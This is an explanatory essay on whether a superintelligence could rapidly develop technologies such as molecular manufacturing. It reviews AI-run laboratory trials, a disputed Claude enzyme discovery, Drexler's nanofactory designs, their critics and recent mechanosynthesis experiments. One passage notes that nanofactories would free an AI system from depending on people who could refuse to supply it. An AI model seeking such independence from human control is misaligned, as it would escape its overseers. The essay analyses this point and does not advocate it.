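Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), stands between these positions. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when other things are scarce, and names five that limit it:

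- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would still need a bigger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that even a far better mind could predict only slightly further ahead.
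- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can be used to get around them. For example, a better method might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He guesses that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He also guesses that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He notes that the same few people often make them and many came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

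The CRISPR example shows that a lack of ideas can delay a discovery for decades, but not how often that happens, because Amodei chose it from among the successes. The tenfold figure is his own judgement as a former biologist. His approach is still more useful than either extreme because it allows a different answer for each technology.

### What AI does in real laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that reads the results and chooses what to try next. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its builders reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

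Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought that in about two-thirds of the cases the A-Lab had probably made a known material in which certain atoms were randomly mixed, while the software reported a new one with the same atoms in an ordered arrangement. The laboratory's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, conceded that people could analyse the data better but said the aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do. The robots worked fast, but the mistakes came from interpreting the results, which a superintelligence should do much better than the A-Lab's software.

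Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which two versions of its AI model Claude designed small proteins to stick to 15 target proteins. Claude ran existing design software on its own in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, a job that takes specialists weeks or months per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 22 to 35 per cent of designs succeeded, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic gives as typical.

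Almost three-quarters of the designs failed, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly worked. This hardly mattered, because the companies could test many designs at once and needed only a few good ones. The laboratory work still took weeks, which is now much longer than the design takes. Even a design that sticks to its target is only an early step towards a drug.

The same report describes a contract laboratory that took four days to deliver its finished report on one chemical sample, although each instrument run takes only minutes. Claude analysed the raw data in under half an hour. Much of the delay in present laboratories is probably avoidable waiting like this.

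Unless it had capable robots, a superintelligence would need people to do its laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well AI advice helps beginners do such work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, but a random half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

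Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further, on average, through the steps of each task. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

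So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task of this sort by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old, and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes about materials. It is harder to guess whether they could teach a beginner to handle cells without contaminating them, because people learn that partly by practice.

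### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an arrangement of genes resembling CRISPR "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*, 2026). Claude had been told to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked 20 candidates. One copy noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an already known enzyme.

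Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people did the laboratory work. Their first experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Nobody yet knows what the system is for, and other scientists have not reviewed the paper.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as saying that he had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.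 He thinks Claude may have been trained on related information, but considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. Scripps News reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Amodei has said that a team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system.

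If Mestre is right, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own, while if Anthropic is right, Claude did in a day a search that would take an expert weeks or months. Either way, the time saved was in searching data that biologists had already collected. Finding out what the system does, and whether it can edit genes, will take slower laboratory work. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told the reporters that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

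### Two hundred experiments in a row

Suppose a new technology needs 200 experiments, each of which takes three days and depends on the result of the one before. Nobody knows the real number for molecular manufacturing, so these figures are only an illustration. The experiments alone take 600 days, or about 20 months. If human scientists think for a week between experiments, the project takes about five and a half years. A superintelligence that thinks instantly would still need the 20 months, so it would finish a little over three times as fast.

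To do better, it must change the experiments:

| Change | Successive rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3 days | 600 days |
| Calculation replaces three experiments in four | 50 | 3 days | 150 days |
| Parallel runs cover five steps at a time | 40 | 3 days | 120 days |
| Apparatus works ten times as fast | 200 | 7.2 hours | 60 days |
| All three | 10 | 7.2 hours | 3 days |

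The superintelligence can save time by running the possible next experiments in parallel instead of waiting to learn which one it needs. If each experiment has two possible results, covering five steps at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 simultaneous experiments. Covering ten steps takes 1,023 and cuts the total time to 60 days, while covering all 200 would take about 10^60, far more than anyone could run. If each experiment had ten possible results, five steps would already need 11,111. This approach fails if an experiment needs a material that only the previous one can produce.

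Faster equipment has limits too. If cells need two and a half of the three days to grow, a robot that handles them instantly reduces the total only to 500 days.

The last row of the table is the most favorable to Yudkowsky and Soares, because three moderate improvements together make the work 200 times faster. But someone has to build the faster apparatus first, and if that takes six months, the whole project takes six months and three days.

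## How molecular manufacturing is meant to work

Nobody knows how many experiments molecular manufacturing would need, so its proponents have tried to calculate as much as they can beforehand. K. Eric Drexler made the most thorough attempt in his textbook *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The book starts with the physics of small moving parts and ends with a design for a desktop factory that would turn simple chemicals into a one-kilogram product in about an hour.

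Drexler's machines consist of diamondoid materials, stiff networks of carbon and a few other elements that resemble diamond. He chose these materials largely because they are easy to model, and he wasn't trying to design something that the chemists of 1992 could build. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), he explains that stiff parts tolerate small errors in the computed forces and have only one shape, whereas a protein chain could fold into a great many. But he concedes that stiff structures will be among the hardest to make. Softer molecules are easier to make but harder to predict, so for now researchers have to choose between devices they can analyse and devices they can build, and *Nanosystems* is mostly about the first kind.

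Drexler cites the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every living cell, as evidence that the general idea works. A ribosome takes small reactive molecules, holds them in position one after another and joins them in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. This shows that a molecular machine can build precise products under instructions, but not that one can do so at the speed and accuracy Drexler expects. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 building blocks a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong, while a machine described in *Nanosystems* would perform a million operations a second and make one mistake in 10^15.

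### From raw chemicals to a finished product

The raw material is a solution of small organic molecules, which the factory must first purify. Drexler's design does this with moving receptors, which are pockets shaped to hold one kind of molecule. A receptor picks up a molecule from the solution, carries it through the factory wall and releases it on the other side. Some receptors will pick up the wrong molecule, so the design uses several sets in a row. If each set let through one impurity in a thousand, five sets would let through one in 10^15.

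The inside of the factory contains nothing for the molecules to react with by accident. Machinery attaches each molecule to a holder and removes some of its atoms, which makes it highly reactive. In a flask, it would react with whatever it hit first, but the holder keeps it away from everything until it reaches the one place where it should react.

The next step is mechanosynthesis, forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. A diamond surface is usually covered with hydrogen atoms that keep it from reacting, so a tool must remove the hydrogen from a spot before carbon can be added there. One proposed tool ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, with nothing attached to the outer one. That outer carbon binds hydrogen about 35 kilocalories per mole more strongly than the diamond does, so the hydrogen moves to the tool and stays there. Errors of several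 kilocalories per mole are common in density functional theory, but they are too small to change the predicted direction of this reaction. Another tool then presses a small carbon-bearing molecule against the bare spot, where it forms a bond.

Pressing can also take the place of heat. A push of one nanonewton over a tenth of a nanometre supplies about 14 kilocalories per mole. If all that energy went into overcoming a reaction's barrier, the reaction would go about 30 billion times faster at room temperature. Ordinary chemistry still determines which bonds can form, so the tool does not pick up atoms as fingers would. Drexler insists that engineers must analyse these steps as chemical reactions.

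*Nanosystems* describes two kinds of machine for this work. In a molecular mill, one conveyor carries tools and another carries workpieces, and rollers press them together as they pass. Each station repeats a single reaction, so the mill needs no instructions but can make only one part. A manipulator is a programmable arm that can make many parts. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a popular account in which Drexler compares the arm's tools to single-shot staplers. Each tool arrives loaded with a few atoms and attaches them to the workpiece. The arm then withdraws the empty tool through a tube down its middle and brings up a new one.

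The factory uses mills to make small, standard blocks, up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and manipulators to assemble the blocks into products. These are the first steps in convergent assembly, in which small machines make small parts, larger machines join those into bigger parts, and so on up to the finished object. Drexler's example is a car built from a thousand pieces, each built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down to molecules. A car contains roughly 10^28 or 10^29 atoms, and 1,000^10 is 10^30, so ten levels are enough. The desktop factory also has ten stages, and its products measure about 20 centimetres.

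A single arm that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to make one kilogram of diamond, a problem that people often raise about molecular machines. Convergent assembly avoids it because an enormous number of arms can work at once on separate blocks. No arm has to reach across the whole product.

### How stiffness keeps errors rare

At room temperature everything vibrates, including the tip of a tool. If the tip moves too far at the wrong moment, it may form a bond with the wrong atom. Its typical displacement in any one direction is

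σ = √(kT / k_s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness of the machine that holds the tip, in newtons per metre. At 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ comes to about 0.02 nanometres, while neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart.

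So a typical vibration is harmless, but a machine that performs 10^25 operations will also meet very untypical ones. The probability that the tip is more than a distance d to the side of its target is

P = exp(−k_s d² / 2kT)

The quantity k_s d²/2 is the energy needed to push the tip that far. Drexler takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance for d, and the formula then gives these results:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement | Energy to move the tip 0.15 nm | Chance of being that far off |
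|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 nm | 14 kT | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 27 kT | 1.6 × 10^-12 |
| 20 | 0.014 nm | 54 kT | 2.6 × 10^-24 |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre reduces the typical displacement by less than a third, but it makes errors more than 600 billion times rarer. This is why Drexler can predict such low error rates without assuming exotic physics. He designs for a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre and gives an error rate of about 10^-15 as an example, which leaves a margin.

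The margin depends a lot on the tolerance, though. If a reaction goes wrong when the tip is 0.12 nanometres off, rather than 0.15, the chance of an error at 20 newtons per metre rises from 2.6 × 10^-24 to about 8 × 10^-16. The tolerance depends on the chemistry of each reaction. The formula also covers only errors of position. A correctly placed tip might still form the wrong bond, for instance because the surface atoms rearrange unexpectedly.

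For a rough idea of what gives an arm its stiffness, we can treat it as a solid rod fixed at one end. The force needed to bend such a rod sideways gives

k_s = 3πEw⁴ / 64L³

where E is the stiffness of the material (about 10^12 pascals for diamond), w is the rod's width and L its length. The arm in *Nanosystems* is about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, so a solid diamond rod of that size would have a stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre. The real design is much less stiff because it has joints and a hollow middle. Halving the width would divide the stiffness by 16, to about 7.5, which is too floppy. This is why Drexler made the arms thick and stubby.

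A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If the factory places them one at a time and makes one error in 10^15, it will misplace about 50 billion of them. But a block a thousandth of a millimetre across contains only about 180 billion atoms, so fewer than one block in 5,000 would contain an error. At one error in 10^12, the rate in Drexler's popular account, about one block in six would. The factory therefore needs either very low error rates or products that still work with some faulty blocks. It also needs spare machinery, because natural radiation will keep breaking molecular parts.

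Smaller and simpler devices can be less accurate. Freitas and Merkle describe a "minimal" assembler from *Nanosystems* with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Drexler allowed it an error rate of 10^-8. At one operation per atom, about four in five copies would contain no errors.

### Why small machines are fast, and how much heat they produce

A machine's natural frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness-to-mass ratio. If we shrink the machine tenfold in every direction, its stiffness falls tenfold but its mass falls a thousandfold, so its parts can move back and forth ten times as often. The smaller parts travel at about the same speed but have less far to go. An industrial robot about a metre long might make one movement a second. By the same rule, an arm 100 nanometres long could make ten million.

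Drexler assumes only a million operations per second. If each operation moves a part ten nanometres, the part travels at about a centimetre per second. Slower movement wastes less energy, because the drag on a molecular part rises roughly in proportion to its speed.

Rintamaki (2024), reviewing the book in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, missed this point about size and doubted that the arm could place atoms any faster than a scanning probe microscope, which uses a fine needle to image surfaces and can push single atoms around. Mark Friedenbach, whose comments appear in the review, replied that the microscope is slow because large parts move its needle, and a molecular arm would not have those parts. Rintamaki concludes overall that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would turn out slower and weaker than Drexler expects.

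According to Rintamaki, the arm contains about four million atoms, so at a million atoms a second it could process its own mass in about four seconds. The factory would need about 1.4 × 10^16 arms to place a kilogram of carbon in an hour, but together the arms would weigh only about a gram. The time needed to place atoms therefore doesn't explain why the factory takes an hour.

The large machines at the end of the line take up most of the time. A machine ten times as long works ten times more slowly, so the factory needs ten times the weight of machinery to process material at the same rate. Drexler accepts that although molecular machines can be about a million times as productive as conventional ones of the same weight, a complete factory cannot be. He expects its output to be similar to that of the final assembly stage of an ordinary factory, which joins finished components. The molecular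 factory would also make the components from raw chemicals.

The desktop factory weighs about a kilogram. Freitas and Merkle point out that it could therefore copy itself in about an hour, if it can make every component it contains. This condition is demanding because a factory that cannot make one essential bearing or pump must get it elsewhere.

Waste heat is the other limit on speed. Freitas and Merkle, drawing on calculations in *Nanosystems*, report that a manipulator making a million operations a second gives off about 0.1 picowatts (10^-13 watts), and a mill about a hundredth of that. Placing a kilogram of carbon one atom at a time would then produce about 1.4 kilowatt-hours of heat with manipulators but only 0.014 with mills, which is a good reason to use mills wherever possible.

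These figures leave out most of the energy that the reactions can waste. For a different assembler, Freitas and Merkle assume that every new bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains. That comes to about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of carbon, roughly the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. A factory that made a kilogram in an hour would give off about 15 kilowatts of heat. Drexler proposes to remove heat with coolant in branching channels like blood vessels, and calculates that this could cool a cubic centimetre of machinery giving off 100 kilowatts. If that is even roughly right, the factory would not overheat.

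### Nanomaterials, free replicators and nanofactories

Molecular manufacturing differs from most of what is now called nanotechnology, though people often confuse the two. Carbon nanotubes and the fine particles in sunscreen are nanomaterials, which manufacturers produce in bulk with fairly ordinary chemistry. Some nanomaterials are very useful, but nobody can program them to assemble into a product such as a computer. Open Philanthropy notes that the 2015 United States budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, while no focused programme existed for molecular manufacturing. Spending on "nanotechnology" is therefore a poor measure of progress towards a nanofactory.

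Drexler's earlier work is another source of confusion. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself. It would contain a computer, several arms and a supply of instructions. He estimated its size at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, at a million atoms a second. Drexler also raised the possibility of such machines escaping and turning the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

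Drexler has since abandoned free replicators as a way to make things. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that such replicators are unnecessary. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarizes the paper as showing that systems that don't copy themselves make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient.

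His figures from 1986 help explain why. The computer accounts for 100 million of the replicator's 150 million atoms, so two-thirds of each machine's work would go into building a computer for the next one. Each replicator would also have to find its own fuel and raw materials and withstand conditions outside. In a nanofactory, one computer can direct a vast number of arms, while pipes and cables supply purified chemicals and power. Many of the machines can be simple mills that do only one thing. No machine can copy itself, although together they might make the parts for another factory.

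This also makes a nanofactory much safer in one respect. It is fixed in place, it can't live off natural materials, and it stops if someone cuts off its power. Phoenix and Drexler still thought somebody could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and they would gain little, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. But they considered ordinary weapons made in nanofactories a more serious danger, because weapons would be easier to build and governments would want them. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler has suggested that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excludes weapons, though that would only help if nobody could build an unrestricted one.

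Phoenix's 2003 paper *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* shows the same change of approach. He argued that a single molecular fabricator has little practical use because its products are so small, and worked out how to combine a very large number of them into one programmable factory. His design covers reliability, radiation damage and how long the factory would take to duplicate itself. Forecasters who mention "nanotechnology" might mean a factory like this, a free replicator or a new kind of paint, so it is worth checking which.

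### Why forecasts give it so much weight

A nanofactory could make both the prototype of a new product and as many copies as anyone wanted, without new equipment or suppliers. Open Philanthropy expects this to speed up development, since engineers could make and test each new version on the spot. Once nanofactories existed, most of the remaining work would be design, and a superintelligence should be very good at that. This is probably the main reason Bostrom could put such different technologies under one heading.

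*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that even in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build every object that could exist. Some stable structures may have no workable order of assembly, and a machine that works best with diamond would be poorly suited to making food. The range of possible products would still be very wide. The Foresight Institute gives the example of a laptop with a billion processors.

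Some of the excitement about molecular manufacturing comes from the better materials it might produce. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, in MIT Technology Review, describes a material more than 50 times as strong as steel of the same weight, which a manufacturer could use to make a 100-pound Cadillac. That strength is consistent with Drexler's calculations, but a car also has to be stiff, and diamond is only about 12 times as stiff as steel of the same weight. The weight of parts that must not bend would therefore fall by much less than a factor of 50, and the glass and tyres would weigh the same as now unless they were replaced too.

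The raw materials would be common and cheap. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts them at 10 to 50 cents per kilogram, with propane as a source of carbon, and expects them to account for most of the basic cost of production. That is true only if the factory uses little energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 15 kilowatt-hours of the wasteful assembler would cost $1.50, several times as much as the propane. But even a few dollars per kilogram would be extraordinarily cheap for a computer or a medical instrument. (The estimate leaves out development, distribution and legal costs, which for a medical instrument would be most of the price.)

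Cheap inputs also matter to forecasters because they would make export controls much less effective and an AI system much less dependent on people who could refuse to supply it. A company that wants advanced computer chips today depends on factories that cost billions of dollars, very pure chemicals from specialised suppliers, and lithography machines sold only by ASML in the Netherlands. A government can restrict a rival's access to any of these. A state or an AI system with a nanofactory could make chips, and more nanofactories, from simple chemicals and electricity.

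A nanofactory would still depend on some outside resources. It rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another, so it would need a supply of lithium or uranium to make products that contain them. It would also need land, power and somewhere to put its heat, and these would become more important as the number of factories grew.

Drexler himself now thinks that forecasts can do without molecular manufacturing. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because AI-driven robots, factories and research would have broadly similar effects on the world. His argument is reasonable if the question is whether AI will greatly increase what people can produce. But it doesn't support Bostrom's list, because ordinary robots could build many power stations without being able to repair damaged cells.

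In the same article, Drexler says that the path to a nanofactory is still long and requires several generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine the speed of progress. If he is right, a superintelligence could shorten the path considerably. The commenter who runs a nanotechnology company instead expects years of laboratory work. A nanofactory could not speed up the experiments needed to build the first one.

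## Whether molecular manufacturing is possible

Nobody has built a machine like those in *Nanosystems*, and some scientists have argued that nobody can. The best known was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He thought the chemistry would not work. The physicist Richard Jones worries instead that stiff machinery is badly suited to the molecular scale. Experiments with microscope probes can now settle part of this dispute.

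### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley imagined a robot that builds things one atom at a time. When it adds an atom, perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms shift as bonds form and break, so it would need many fingers to control them all. But the fingers are made of atoms too, and they can't all fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

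Drexler replied in an open letter, the first of four in the exchange Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would guide into place reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. If two molecules react wrongly, the engineer must change their positions, use different molecules or make something else.

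That answers the "fat fingers" objection but only part of the "sticky fingers" objection. A tool must hold its molecule firmly and then release it at the right moment. When the tool pulls away, the molecule's bond to the tool must break before its new bond does, and whether this happens depends on the particular bonds.

Smalley then changed his argument. Drexler had compared his machines to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that enzymes work only in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or titanium, and that a machine that worked without water would need chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, and that keeping the molecules apart until they were in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. In the last letter, Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two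 molecules react, but said they would usually react in the wrong way. He expected the list of reliable reactions to be "very, very short".

The Foresight Institute presents Smalley's remarks about enzymes as a concession that assemblers could do precise chemistry. He did write something like that, but he was arguing that such tools could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". He was wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with almost no water. His point about the short list is more serious, and neither man could answer it in 2003 with a measured success rate.

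### Jones's case for soft machines

*Soft Machines* (Jones, 2004) argues that Drexler took his engineering from the human scale, where conditions are very different. To something the size of a protein, water is extremely thick, other molecules collide with it constantly, and surfaces tend to stick together. Biological machines are soft and make use of all this. Random motion brings their parts together, sticky patches hold the parts in place, and many proteins do their work by changing shape. A stiff machine gains nothing from random motion, so its designer has to suppress that motion. Jones doesn't claim, however, that molecular manufacturing would break a law of physics.

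This is a good reason to prefer soft machines for work in water, such as inside the body. It is a weaker objection to a nanofactory, which would be dry inside and, according to Drexler's figures, stiff enough to keep vibration from causing errors. But Jones also raises more specific problems that a dry factory would face.

One is surface reconstruction. An atom inside a diamond has four neighbours, while an atom at the surface has fewer and may shift to bond with the atoms beside it. This matters in a machine part a few nanometres wide because a large share of its atoms are at the surface. Calculations suggest that the outside of a bare diamond particle that small can curl up into something like a fullerene. Drexler's designs prevent this by covering the parts with hydrogen, but the exposed atoms may rearrange wherever a tool has removed the hydrogen.

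*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company trying to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. When the researchers removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows of a bare surface, the remaining atoms formed a new pair across the gap, even at 4 kelvin. Engineers would therefore have to check that a part is stable at every stage of construction, as well as when it is finished.

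Friction is another problem, because small machines have a lot of surface area for their volume and sliding parts can lose energy as vibration. The evidence is fairly encouraging. In 2000 the Berkeley physicists John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid the inner tubes of nested carbon nanotubes in and out and saw no wear. But nanotubes are unusually smooth, and a factory would also need gears and bearings that work under load.

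Contamination is another problem, since a single stray molecule could react with a tool and ruin it. Using a very small sealed chamber reduces the risk. In a very good laboratory vacuum (10^-10 torr), a cubic centimetre still contains about three million gas molecules, but a chamber a thousandth of a millimetre across at the same pressure would have only about three chances in a million of containing one. However, molecules can also come off the walls, and the factory has to let raw materials in without letting anything else through. Jones thinks that Drexler's supporters underestimate how hard this is.

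These objections don't apply equally to every version of molecular manufacturing:

| Objection | Stiff machines in a vacuum | Soft machines in water |
|---|---|---|
| No room for fingers around every atom | No, if tools hold molecules | No, if tools hold molecules |
| Molecules react in the wrong way | Yes | Yes |
| Surfaces rearrange | Yes | Much less |
| Dry parts rub together | Yes | No, but water slows them |
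| Stray molecules ruin tools | Yes, severely | Yes, but less |
| Products must survive in water | No | Yes |

Wrong reactions are the most important problem in the table, because no choice of material avoids them and only experiments can show how common they are.

### The review of 2006

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in late 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the whole federal nanotechnology programme.

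The reviewers accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science and that people could calculate what such machines might do. But they found the claims hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas lacked laboratory demonstrations. They concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or which line of research would lead to them. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models.

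This cautious verdict did not support Smalley's view that the machines were impossible, but it cast doubt on the figures that make *Nanosystems* exciting, such as a million operations a second with one error in 10^15. Without figures close to those, a nanofactory might be possible but too slow or unreliable to matter much.

### Building with microscope probes

Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of scanning probe microscope. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures the tiny electric current between its tip and the surface, while an atomic force microscope measures the force between them.

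In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of a force microscope gently against a silicon surface and removed one chosen atom. They also put a single atom into a gap they had made, and used no voltage for either step. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between the tip and a layer of tin at room temperature. They wrote the letters "Si" with about a dozen silicon atoms in an hour and a half, or one atom every seven or eight minutes, while Drexler's arms would be several hundred million times faster.

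A more practical technique uses the current from the tip to knock hydrogen off silicon. Researchers then let in a gas such as phosphine, which reacts only at the bare spots and leaves phosphorus atoms there. They have used this technique to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom. However, the gas molecules arrive at random angles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, note that the method has so far achieved true atomic precision with only a few elements and gases.

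Meanwhile, theorists produced a much longer list of reactions than Smalley expected. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published calculations for nine tools that could build diamond and make more of the same tools. They described 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps, and looked for side reactions that could spoil them. The work was all simulation and took more than 100,000 hours of processor time.

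### The carbon experiments of 2025 and 2026

Researchers rarely know which atoms are at the end of a microscope tip, so the tip is an unreliable chemical tool. Barrera and colleagues, who also work at CBN, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. Their probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top. Specially designed molecules stand upright on the surface below it, and each one acts as a fine tip that forms an image of the probe. These molecules can also react with the probe, and chemists know their structure because they made them.

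Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and two carbon atoms on top, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, which leaves the outer carbon highly reactive. They line it up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero and bring the two closer by 0.05 nanometres at a time, taking an image after each approach. The molecule removed the chosen atom in 27 of 28 trials. It is essentially the hydrogen-removing tool that Drexler proposed, used on silicon instead of diamond.

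Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went further in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They used a voltage to clear two hydrogen atoms from the probe and then pressed a molecule's two carbon atoms against the gap. When the molecule pulled away, the carbon usually stayed behind. The team also added a second pair of carbon atoms on top of the first, to form a chain of four. They measured the success rate for each step in building two such chains side by side:

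| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. The team's largest pattern was an X shape made of 18 carbon atoms.

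Smalley's last letter doesn't fit these results well. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without liquid or enzymes, and simple mechanical motion produced the intended result most of the time. The tools weren't too sticky either. But researchers have still shown very few reactions to work this way, as he predicted.

The experiments also show when calculation is enough to predict a reaction. In the hydrogen experiment, the new bond was stronger than the old one by about 46 kilocalories per mole, far more than the usual error in such calculations, and the reaction went as predicted. For the carbon pair, the two bonds differed by only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole. If anything, the calculation favoured the tool keeping its carbon, yet the tool usually gave it up. A superintelligence with today's methods could have predicted the first result with confidence, but would probably have had to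 run the second experiment to learn its result.

Preparing the surface made a large difference. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues report, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent), and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the cage's germanium atom. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a much warmer 77 kelvin. A run of 163 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

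All these error rates are far higher than one in 10^15. At a 93 per cent success rate per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. Vibration can't be the main cause of the errors, because atoms vibrate far less at 4 kelvin than at room temperature. Of the 24 failures among 351 attempts in the carbon experiment, nine took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, and the team could find no clear cause for 11 others. Drexler's formula for positional errors doesn't cover failures like these. Error correction might help, and Blue's team did remove one stray silicon atom left behind by an earlier step. But they first had to find it in an image, and doing that in a factory would be slow.

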